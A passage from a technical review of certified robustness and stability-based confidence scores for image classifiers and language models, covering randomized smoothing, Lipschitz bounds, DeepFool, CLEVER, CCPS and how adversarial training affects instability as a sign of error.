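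The guarantee is much weaker for l-infinity changes. Changing all d values of an image by ε produces a change with an l2 norm of ε√d, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d. For CIFAR-10, the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. The best SmoothAdv networks have a certified accuracy of 25% at about that radius, while the best networks for this l-infinity budget have 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet, the budget of 4/255 requires an l2 radius of 6.1, which could not be proved even with a million unanimous votes at σ = 1.0. An l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet guarantees protection against l-infinity changes of only a third of one brightness step.

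Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, for example, makes the noise four times weaker, so in principle σ and the certified radius could grow along with √d. In practice, researchers use the same three noise levels for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, although √d is seven times as large for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Uniform noise does give good results for l1, but for l-infinity, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still describes the conversion from l2 as the state of the art in smoothing.

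### Certificates without sampling

Some certificates bound a network's outputs directly, so they need no votes and have no chance of error. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that, for networks with the usual activation function, checking exactly whether any allowed change alters the answer is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it efficiently in general. Practical methods therefore calculate a safe but imprecise bound.

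One approach limits how fast the logits can change. If an l2 change of length r can alter the gap between any two logits by at most K × r, the certified radius is the logit margin divided by K. For the cat picture, with a margin of 2, K = 1.41 gives a radius of 1.41. Dividing all the logits by two would halve both the margin and K, so the radius would stay the same.

Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives an upper bound for the whole network, but it can be far too high. If each of 30 layers could stretch a change by a factor of 1.2, the product would be 237, and the radius would shrink to 0.006. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They trained networks with up to two billion weights. On ImageNet, their best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 22.4%, compared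 with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type, and the clean accuracy was 41.0%.

Smoothing with a diffusion model reached 54.3% and 77.1% on the same measures. Its classifier had the advantage of being pretrained on a larger collection of images, but the method needed thousands of passes per image, while the network by Hu and colleagues needs one. On CIFAR-10, with extra generated images, their network had 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42.

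For l-infinity budgets, interval bound propagation is more common. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculates the possible range of every number in each layer, up to the logits. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is higher than the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

The ranges grow too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If two units in a layer both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero. But the method uses only each unit's range, so it gives the difference a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

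Certified training makes up for this by training the network on the highest loss that the ranges allow. This is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. Networks trained only on the upper bound are easy to certify but less accurate, while adversarially trained networks are hard to certify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that all the leading methods now combine the two bounds. Surprisingly, training with bounds tighter than intervals usually gives worse networks, apparently because the loss is harder to minimise.

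For the lower end, Melis and colleagues train a student network using an adversarially trained teacher. The student learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, and a second term in the loss keeps the intervals narrow. In their comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 points over a method that copies the teacher's internal features.

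### Certified wrong answers

All these certificates show that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct. If 99% of the noisy copies of a dog picture receive the label "cat", then with σ = 0.5 the answer "cat" has a radius of 1.16, the same as for a cat picture with 99% agreement. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because researchers compare the answers with known labels. Someone classifying a new image has no known label and sees only the answer and its radius.

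On every CIFAR-10 image, a classifier that always answers "frog" would receive the largest radius provable from the votes, but its certified accuracy would be 10%. A radius can also be too large for the task. Tramèr and colleagues tested a provably robust MNIST network that often kept its label after changes to an image made people see a different digit.

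## How is the stability of an answer turned into a confidence score?

A stability score measures how easily a network's answer changes. The simplest methods classify a few altered copies of an image and record how often the label stays the same or how much the confidence changes. Other methods estimate the distance to the nearest change of label, or perturb the network's internal values instead of the image. These scores don't come with a proof, unlike the certified radius of randomized smoothing, but most take far fewer passes through the network.

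### Label stability and change in confidence

Suppose x is an image and x_1 to x_n are copies with mild changes, such as a rotation of two degrees or a little noise. If c is the maximum softmax probability, the two basic scores are

label stability = (number of copies with the same label as x) / n

mean change in confidence = (1/n) × Σ_i |c(x_i) − c(x)|

The Decision Consistency Framework of Kalita and Singh records the label stability and the movement in confidence, then combines them into a single consistency score. The basic scores take n + 1 forward passes and need only the network's outputs. Here is an invented example with six copies:

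| Image | Cat | Dog | Frog | Label | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | cat | |
| Rotated left | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | cat | 0.02 |
| Rotated right | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 | cat | 0.05 |
| Shifted | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.06 | cat | 0.02 |
| Brightened | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 | cat | 0.06 |
| Noisy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.04 | dog | 0.11 |
| Compressed | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | dog | 0.00 |

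Four of the six copies keep the label "cat", so the label stability is 0.67. The changes in confidence add up to 0.26, and their mean is 0.043.

A change of label doesn't always affect the second score. For the compressed copy, the label changes from cat to dog, but the highest probability is 0.60 both times, so the change in confidence is zero. Following the probability of "cat" instead would give a change of 0.24 for this copy and raise the mean to 0.087. Label stability doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the label the same. If the probability of "cat" fell from 0.95 to 0.51 on every copy, label stability would still be 100%.

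Label stability is also coarse when there are few copies. With six copies, an answer that stays the same under 90% of such changes has a 53% chance of staying the same on all six, and it then gets the same score as an answer that never changes. Converting label stability into a probability requires labelled images, to count how often answers with a given score are correct, because a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that the answer has a 67% chance of being right.

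### Averaging the copies

Test-time augmentation uses the same copies but averages the probabilities:

average p_k = (1/(n + 1)) × Σ_i p_k(x_i), including the original image

In the example, the averages are 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for frog, so the answer is "cat" with a confidence of 0.55. People mostly use this method to improve accuracy, because mistakes on individual copies can cancel out. The averaged probability is also a confidence score, but it doesn't measure how much the copies disagree.

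Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each on every copy of one image. On another image, it gives "cat" a probability of 1 on half the copies and "dog" a probability of 1 on the rest. The average probabilities are 0.5 for both images, but the copies disagree only in the second case. Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread, from 0 bits for complete certainty to 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Subtracting the average entropy of the copies from the entropy of their average probabilities separates the two images, giving 1 − 1 = 0 for the first and 1 − 0 = 1 for the second. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) describes this subtraction for several models trained on resampled data, but its printed formula has the sign reversed.

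The score can also be learned from the copies, without a fixed formula. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, train a second classifier that takes the network's outputs on transformed copies of an image and predicts whether the network's answer is wrong. In their example, two photographs have the same maximum softmax probability, but the probabilities fluctuate across copies of the misclassified one and are fairly stable across copies of the other. Their method can learn which fluctuations matter, but it needs labelled images.

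### Distance to the nearest change of label

Random copies can miss a small change that would flip the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, search for the shortest such change. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the solution is exact:

shortest change = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖

In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a score of 0.5, ‖w‖ is 0.554 and the distance is 0.90. With more classes, the estimated distance to the boundary with class k is

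(z_top − z_k) / ‖gradient of (z_top − z_k)‖

where z_top is the highest logit. The smallest of these distances is the score. For the cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the gap is 2 to dog and 3 to frog. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths 4 and 10, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3. The nearest boundary is then the one with frog, even though dog has the second-highest logit. The logit margin alone would not show this.

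A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool moves to the estimated boundary, calculates new gradients there and repeats this until the label changes. In practice, it then lengthens the total change slightly, for example by 2%, to make sure the image crosses the boundary, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

We can compare DeepFool's estimate with the true distance on the two-pixel picture from the explanation of PGD. The picture's score for "cat" was 0.4 − 5a + 2b − 60ab, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. DeepFool's first step goes to a = 0.069 and b = −0.028, which lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.11. The next step goes to a = 0.093 and b = −0.012, where the score is −0.02 and the label has changed. The total change has a length of 0.094, but the nearest point on the boundary, at a = 0.070 and b = 0.024, is only 0.074 away. DeepFool's result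 is an upper bound on the distance, and here it is more than a quarter too high.

With ten classes, each step takes one forward pass and ten backward passes, one for each logit. According to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2017), DeepFool finds smaller changes than FGSM. Another review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reports that for common networks, almost all test images were very close to a boundary. Since these networks classify most test images correctly, a short distance alone doesn't indicate an error, though differences in distance between images might be informative.

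### The CLEVER score

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, which estimates the distance without running an attack. Like some certificates that need no sampling, it divides the gap between two logits by K, a limit on how fast that gap can change. But it estimates K from the network's behaviour near the image instead of proving it.

The method calculates the gradient of the gap at many random points around the image and keeps the greatest gradient length from each batch of points. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the greatest length anywhere in that neighbourhood. If the estimate is 3.6 and the gap between cat and dog is 2, the score is 2 divided by 3.6, or 0.56. With 50 batches of 100 points, the calculation takes 5,000 forward and backward passes for each rival class.

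The score is not a guarantee, because random points can miss a small region where the gap changes quickly. But in the paper's experiments, CLEVER scores were consistent with the sizes of the adversarial examples that powerful attacks found.

Gradient masking can also distort the CLEVER score. If a network first rounds the pixel values, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the estimate of K is zero and the distance appears infinite. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use BPDA to handle such steps, as the adaptive attacks on MeanSparse did, and derive a second version of the score for twice-differentiable classifiers.

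### The gradient at the image

The cheapest score uses only the gradient at the image itself. One forward and one backward pass are enough to calculate

sensitivity = ‖gradient of p_top with respect to x‖

where p_top is the maximum softmax probability. A low sensitivity suggests a stable answer, but only for very small changes, because the score uses only the slope at the starting point, as FGSM does.

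The softmax can also make a fragile answer look stable. Multiplying all the logits by 100, which can cause gradient masking, also reduces the sensitivity to nearly zero for most images. Dividing the logit gap by the length of its gradient avoids this problem and gives the distance that DeepFool estimates in its first step.

For a linear classifier with two classes, all three scores rank images in the same order as the maximum softmax probability, so they add no information to ordinary confidence. The sensitivity is p(1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of either class, so it depends only on the confidence. The distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, which rises steadily with |f(x)|, as do label stability under Gaussian noise and the confidence itself. Any extra information in a stability score for a real network must therefore come from the network's curved boundaries or from having more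 than two classes.

### Credibility

Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020), in *Trust but Verify*, don't fix the size of the perturbation in advance. They accept a larger change to the image if it improves the fit enough, where the fit to class k is better when the loss ℓ_k = −log p_k is lower. All classes count towards the fit, not just the predicted one. With equal weights for the classes, their condition amounts to finding the image x′ that minimises

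‖x′ − x‖² + (1/γ) × Σ_k ℓ_k(x′)²

The credibility of class k is then −ℓ_k(x′). A larger γ makes improvements in fit count for less, so the image changes less.

For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the losses are 0.17, 2.17 and 3.17. Their squares add up to 14.8, nearly all of it from dog and frog. The sum is lowest, at 3.6, when the three classes have equal probabilities, so the search tends to make a confident network less certain. The search can lower the sum by at most 11.2. With γ = 200, this limits the squared length of the change to the image to 11.2/200 = 0.056, and its length to √0.056, or 0.24. If "cat" is still far ahead after the search, its lead was hard to remove.

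The method needs no labels or training data. It searches by gradient descent, with one forward and one backward pass per step, and gives more weight to classes with higher losses. The search might not converge for a deep network, but Chamon and colleagues never saw it diverge in their experiments.

The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network with 93% validation accuracy. On clean images, choosing the most credible class was less accurate than the network's normal answer. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, the normal answer was right for a single image in half of the runs, while the most credible class was right for more than 23% of the images. However, PGD targeted only the network and not the credibility search, so an adaptive attack could reduce that figure.

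### Perturbing the probabilities

Detavernier and De Bock leave the input unchanged and ask how wrong the classifier's probabilities could be before its answer changes. Their method is for generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability p(c, f) of a class c and a set of features f. They mix this distribution with an arbitrary other one, p*:

(1 − ε)p + εp*

Here ε is the share of the other distribution, not a limit on changes to pixels. The robustness of an answer is the smallest ε at which some choice of p* can change it. The most damaging p* puts all its probability on the runner-up class with exactly the observed features. If p₁ and p₂ are the joint probabilities of the top class and the runner-up, they tie when (1 − ε)p₁ = (1 − ε)p₂ + ε, so

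robustness = (p₁ − p₂) / (1 + p₁ − p₂)

This takes no extra passes, and it can rank answers differently from confidence. Suppose two classes have joint probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. The confidence is 0.75 and the robustness is 0.020. For a rarer set of features, with joint probabilities of 0.003 and 0.0001, the confidence is 0.97 but the robustness is only 0.003. The classifier is more confident about the rare case, but a smaller error in its probabilities could change its answer there.

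Detavernier and De Bock tested the method on naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class. They used artificial data with three classes and four features, and training sets of 25 to 100 examples. They ranked 1,000 test cases by each score and measured accuracy on the highest-ranked ones. When the training set was small or came from a different distribution than the test set, robustness did better than maximum probability, entropy and three scores based on several models. With more training data and the same distribution for both sets, it did about as well as the others.

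The formula doesn't apply directly to ordinary image classifiers, which estimate the probability of a class given the image but not how probable the image is. Detavernier and De Bock leave deep networks and continuous features to future work.

### Perturbing the activations

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value after the activation function in each layer, and counts how often each label appears over many passes. An answer's "escape noise" is the lowest σ at which its label appears in no more than half of the passes. For example, if the label's share is 100% at σ = 0.1, 80% at 0.2 and 45% at 0.3, the escape noise is 0.3. Using 100 passes at each of ten noise levels would take 1,000 forward passes.

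Noise on the pixels also changes the activations, but only in ways that a change to the image could produce, so Ren and colleagues describe pixel noise as a special case of their method. With very strong noise inside the network, the image no longer affects the answer, so this kind of score is informative only when the noise is moderate.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, escape noise was higher for typical images than for images that a network has to memorise. It also stayed nearly constant during training while the average softmax confidence rose, so it isn't just a measure of logit size. These experiments compared escape noise with measures of how typical an image is, but didn't test whether it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

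Escape noise also depends on the scale of the activations, so comparisons between networks need care. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, doubling a layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights doesn't change any answer. The same noise in that layer then has half the effect, so the escape noise can rise even though the classifier is no more stable.

### Language models

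For a language model, the simplest counterpart to label stability is self-consistency, which generates several answers to a question and uses the share of them that match the most common one as the confidence score. This takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate each answer in full, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, perturb the model's internal values instead. Their method, CCPS, works on the final hidden state, the list of numbers that the model's last step converts into a logit for each possible token. For each token in an answer, CCPS

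1. calculates the direction in which a change to the hidden state lowers the token's probability fastest,
2. moves the hidden state in that direction by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units, and computes new logits each time,
3. summarises the original output and the five responses in 75 numbers, or features, and
4. passes the features to a small neural network that estimates the probability that the whole answer is correct.

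The features include the size of the change needed to make another token the most likely, the length of the gradient, and the gap between the two highest logits after each change. Only the last step of the language model has to run again, so the perturbations take much less computation than generating new answers. But the method needs access to the model's internal values.

The small network learns from answers already labelled correct or incorrect. For multiple-choice questions, it has 9,542 adjustable numbers, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained it on 18,650 answers from the language model being assessed. For open-ended questions, another language model labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. CCPS therefore learns which responses to the perturbations usually go with correct answers, rather than assuming that a stable answer is correct.

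The tests used four language models with 8 to 32 billion weights and the MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 subjects. The table shows the AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers. LitCab learns a correction to the logits, and Calibration-Tuning trains the language model itself to predict whether its answer is correct.

| Model and format | LitCab | Calibration-Tuning | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
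| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, multiple choice | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.816 |
| Mistral Small 24B, multiple choice | 0.782 | 0.565 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, multiple choice | 0.672 | 0.516 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | 0.660 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, open-ended | 0.625 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
| Mistral Small 24B, open-ended | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, open-ended | 0.623 | 0.563 | 0.664 |

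CCPS had the highest AUROC in five of the eight cases and tied in one, while Calibration-Tuning was better in the other two. The improvement in calibration was more consistent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, CCPS had an expected calibration error of 0.042 to 0.046, while the other two methods had errors of at least 0.166. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that, on average, CCPS reduced the calibration error by about 55% and raised the AUROC by 6 points compared with the strongest earlier method. CCPS was also better calibrated than self-consistency on every model and test.

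Some of the other baselines were very weak. They included asking the model whether its answer was correct, predicting whether the model would be right before it answered, and SAPLMA, which trains a classifier on the hidden states without perturbing them. SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51 in every test, no better than guessing.

A fairer test of the perturbations uses the same small network with different features. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen2.5 14B, the 12 features of the original output gave an AUROC of 0.590, the 63 features from the perturbations gave 0.707, and all 75 gave 0.740. The perturbations can't add information that the hidden state lacks, because the hidden state and the model's fixed weights completely determine the responses to them. They probably help by putting the information into a form that a small network can use.

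A method that learns from labelled answers may work less well on unfamiliar questions. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, CCPS reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 with three of the language models, well above Calibration-Tuning's. With Mistral Small, its AUROC was only 0.545 and its calibration error was 0.212.

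## What does robust training share with judging confidence by stability?

Robust training and stability scores both concern how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. Robust training adjusts the weights to reduce this change, while a stability score only measures it. Robust training can also make a network's mistakes more stable, but existing measurements don't show whether it makes instability a weaker sign of error.

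### The shared quantity

Let f(x) be a network's output for an image x, and let D measure the difference between two outputs. Both ideas use

C(x) = maximum or average over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

If D is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match, the average of D over random changes is one minus the label stability. If D is the KL divergence, its maximum over all changes within the budget is the penalty in TRADES. TRADES therefore estimates a kind of stability score for every training image, but uses it only to update the weights.

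The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues is less similar to a stability score, because it uses the true label instead of f(x) and so penalises wrong answers as well as unstable ones. A stability score can't use the true label, because nobody knows it for a new image.

Training and scoring also require different properties of C(x). Training for stability succeeds if C(x) is low on average, whereas a score is useful only if C(x) tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The classifier that always answers "frog" is perfectly stable, but its C(x) is no higher when it is wrong than when it is right.

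### Training on stability without labels

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted networks to give similar outputs for images that look the same to people. In one of their examples, a network gave "fox" a probability of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next. Their loss is

L(x, y) − α × Σ_k p_k(x) × log p_k(x′)

where x′ is the image x with Gaussian noise added. The first term is ordinary training on the clean image and its label y. The second compares the two outputs without using the label, and α sets its weight. The researchers kept noisy images out of the first term because training on them directly had hurt performance. In a task of ranking similar images, it lowered the score from 7,312 to 5,065 at σ = 0.2.

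On ImageNet, stability training barely changed accuracy on clean images (77.9%, compared with 77.8% without it) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG images from 61.1% to 67.9%. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) found that stability training matched or beat training on altered images for specific transformations, and helped more with distortions the network had not seen.

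Zheng and colleagues call the second term a KL divergence, but their formula is a cross-entropy, which also includes the entropy of the clean output. For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and a noisy copy with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the term is 0.73. If the noise had no effect, the term would still be 0.52, and the network could reduce it only by becoming more confident. This loss therefore rewards confidence as well as stability, even when the answer is wrong.

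Virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced, replaces the random noise with a search for the most damaging change. The penalty is

max over r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

averaged over labelled and unlabelled images. The network's current output p(x) stands in for the missing label, which is why the method is "virtual". Training treats p(x) as a fixed target, so the penalty doesn't directly reward more confident outputs on clean images. TRADES later used a very similar penalty.

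As with TRADES, the gradient of the penalty is zero at the unaltered image, so VAT takes a tiny step in a random direction, calculates the gradient there and rescales it to length ε. Near the unaltered image, the penalty is shaped like a bowl that is steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the bowl curves nine times as strongly along one pixel as along another. A random direction of (0.6, 0.8) then becomes (0.99, 0.15), which is close to the steepest direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) found in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that one such step was enough, so the method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. The table compares VAT's test error with that of a version that uses random changes.

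| Data | No penalty | Random changes | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

These results are good evidence that stability and correctness are connected. Similar images usually belong to the same class, so a decision boundary that runs through a cluster of them is probably in the wrong place. The penalty pushes the boundary into the gaps between clusters, and the few labelled images determine which label each cluster gets. But the results are about a network's overall accuracy, and don't show that its more stable answers are the correct ones. If a cluster gets the wrong label, the network's answers for those images will be just as stable.

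### Four groups of answers

Here, an answer is stable if no change within the budget alters its label. The next table shows what two kinds of training encourage in each group of training images, and what happens if someone uses instability to warn of errors on new images.

| Answer | Training with the true label | Penalty without labels | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | keep it | keep it | none, correctly |
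| Unstable and right | make it stable | make it stable | false alarm |
| Unstable and wrong | make it right | make the current answer stable | correct alarm |
| Stable and wrong | make it right | keep it | missed error |

A classifier's answer can be right or wrong, and it can be stable or unstable under small changes to the image. Adversarial training aims to make every answer both right and stable. Answers that are right but unstable make up the boundary error in the analysis behind TRADES, an adversarial training method. A stability score can only separate stable answers from unstable ones, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

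Some methods treat right and wrong answers differently. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) increases the distance to the decision boundary only for images the network classifies correctly, and uses ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) describes a method called Deep Defense, which pushes correctly classified images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it, in the hope that they will cross to the correct side.

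Robust accuracy measures only how many answers are both right and stable. The best transformer for CIFAR-10 mislabels 42 of 1,000 unaltered images, but the published accuracies don't show how many of those wrong answers are stable. An attack can also change 208 of the right answers, so even if all 42 wrong answers were unstable, they would make up only 42 of the 250 answers flagged as unstable.

The following invented example uses 1,000 images, and clean accuracy is 90% throughout. Training A makes most answers more stable, whether right or wrong, while training B makes only the right answers more stable.

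| | Before | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 720 | 855 | 855 |
| Unstable and right | 180 | 45 | 45 |
| Unstable and wrong | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Stable and wrong | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| All stable answers | 750 | 935 | 885 |
| Share of stable answers that are right | 96.0% | 91.4% | 96.6% |
| AUROC for right against wrong | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Training A raises stability from 75.0% to 93.5%, but instability then identifies only 20 of the 100 errors, down from 70. After training B, instability still identifies 70 errors and causes far fewer false alarms than before training. Robust accuracy is 85.5% in both cases, so it can't show whether stability has become a better or worse sign of correctness.

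### The argument from instability to error

The argument for judging confidence by stability is that errors lie near decision boundaries and that perturbing an image shows how close it is to one. If so, an answer that changes under perturbation is probably wrong.

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence for the first premise. The researchers used DeepFool to estimate how far images lie from the decision boundary on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary on average, with both ordinary and adversarial training. The researchers suggest that cross-entropy penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images until some of them cross it.

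But many correctly classified images are also close to a boundary, including those that have only just crossed it. Some errors may also lie far from any boundary, for example if an unusual dog looks very much like the cats in the training set. We also can't tell from the premise which of two networks is more accurate. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared models trained on the same dataset and found no consistent relationship between robustness, measured by distance to the boundary, and performance on new data.

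Whether the second premise holds depends on the perturbation. Random changes are a weak test because a few noisy copies can easily miss a nearby boundary. It also matters where the noise is added. Ren and colleagues trained networks on data with increasing shares of random labels, which break up the regions that belong to each class. Adding noise to the activations revealed this breakup, but adding it to the pixels showed no consistent pattern. With activation noise, answers changed at lower noise levels as the share of random labels grew.

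Some perturbations within the budget alter what an image shows, so a change of label can also be the right response. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) uses a second network to weaken such perturbations pixel by pixel during training.

Even if both premises are true, most unstable answers can still be right. Suppose 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right answers are unstable. If the network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, 150 of its answers are unstable, and 60 of those (40%) are wrong. If it classifies 990 correctly, 105 are unstable, and only 6 of those (6%) are wrong. Stable answers are wrong much less often, 4.7% of the time in the first case and 0.4% in the second. The argument therefore supports using instability to decide which answers to check first, but not to conclude that a particular answer is wrong.

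### Does robust training weaken the signal?

Robust training could make stability a worse sign of correctness by stabilising wrong answers, as in training A. It could also make stability more informative, because a robust network has both stable and unstable answers. An attack with a budget of 8/255 changes practically every answer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so a stability test at that budget can't distinguish between those answers.

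The most direct evidence comes from Mickisch and colleagues, who replaced half the images in each training batch with PGD images. After the first epochs, the average distance to the boundary fell for misclassified test images but held steady or grew for correctly classified ones. That looks more like training B than training A. However, they estimated the distances with DeepFool, which gives only upper bounds, and ran the adversarial training experiments only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also compared averages without reporting an AUROC. Two groups with different averages can still overlap a lot, so we can't tell whether errors became easier or harder to detect than with ordinary training.

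Ding and colleagues used experiments to explain how training changes these distances, but they didn't compare right and wrong answers. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, estimates the smallest change that would cause each correctly classified image to be misclassified, then lowers the loss at that point, which moves the boundary further from the image. They also proved that when the fixed budget of PGD training is larger than an image's current distance, lowering the worst-case loss doesn't necessarily increase that distance.

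The experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 training images and l2 attacks. After PGD training, 37.8% of the images had a distance to the decision boundary below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. The distance is defined as zero for every misclassified image, however stable the wrong answer is, so the figures combine errors with fragile right answers and don't measure how far wrong answers are from changing. New errors are probably most common among difficult images, so moving more of these images away from the boundary might make stability a weaker sign of confidence, but the experiment doesn't test this.

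In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the logit margin with the estimated distance to the boundary in robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. In most of them, the two measures were closely related, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At 0.86, they put about 93% of image pairs in the same order. In those networks, the logit margin can therefore be used to find answers that an attack could change, with little computation. Measuring the distance as well adds little information, even if both measures are good at revealing errors.

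The correlation was weaker in two CIFAR-10 networks, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues. Both were trained with methods designed to increase distances to the boundary. Such training may make the logit margin less informative about stability, but two networks are little evidence. Ngnawé and colleagues also tested how well the margin detects fragile answers, not wrong ones.

None of these studies settles the question. To do that, a study would have to take an ordinary and an adversarially trained network of the same design, measure the distances for all their test images, and compare the distances separately for right and wrong answers. It would also need to account for the difference in clean accuracy, since the two networks make different mistakes.

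### Matching sensitivity to stated uncertainty

Instead of making every answer stable, training could make a network less confident where its answers are unstable. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose this for language models. Their score is

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ × H(x)

The sensitivity S is the average difference between the model's output for a text x and its outputs for slightly altered versions, such as paraphrases. H is the entropy of the original output, and λ sets its weight. A positive score means the output changes more than the uncertainty measured by H would suggest. In one example, a model had a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02, so with λ = 1 its score was 0.32. After training, its sensitivity was 0.11 and its entropy 0.14, and the score fell to −0.03.

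Training adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first penalises changes in the output, as stability training does. The second penalises positive SUA scores, which the model can reduce by becoming either more stable or less certain. In use, the model declines to answer if the score is above a chosen threshold.

The score measures a mismatch between sensitivity and uncertainty, so it is a poor measure of confidence by itself. A model that is stable, certain and wrong scores near zero, the value the paper describes as ideal. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that the score doesn't detect when the meaning of a text changes but the output doesn't. A model that is evenly split between two answers and doesn't react to paraphrases scores −0.69, so the rule would let it answer. They recommend a separate limit on entropy for such cases.

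They also claim to prove that a low score limits the worst-case risk, but the proof fails. It replaces the largest change in the output with the average change, which can be much smaller. If one paraphrase in 100 changes the output completely and the others have no effect, the average is a hundredth of the maximum. Another step reverses an inequality.

In the paper's question-answering test, the new method detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for self-consistency. The two methods differ in both the model's training and the score, so the gain doesn't show that the score itself is better. The paper doesn't name its benchmarks, which makes the results hard to check.

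## When is a stable answer a correct one?

On clean images, stable answers are correct more often than unstable ones, but a network's ordinary confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than stability does. Stability adds information mainly when that confidence is misleading, as it often is on noisy or attacked images. An attacker who knows about the stability test can make it less reliable.

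Most of the evidence comes from Kalita and Singh, whose preprint of October 2026 compares stability with confidence in 201 runs. They make six copies of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one brightened by 10%, one with 10% more contrast, one with faint noise, one slightly blurred and one compressed as a JPEG. Their consistency score gives equal weight to label stability and to how little the confidence changes:

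consistency score = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − mean change in confidence)

For the earlier picture with a label stability of 0.67 and a mean change in confidence of 0.043, the score is 0.81.

### The flip inequality

A copy can get a different label only if the original's logit margin is small compared with how far the logits move. Let z be the original's logits, Δ the list of changes to them, and ‖Δ‖ the ordinary length of that list. If the label flips, then

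logit margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

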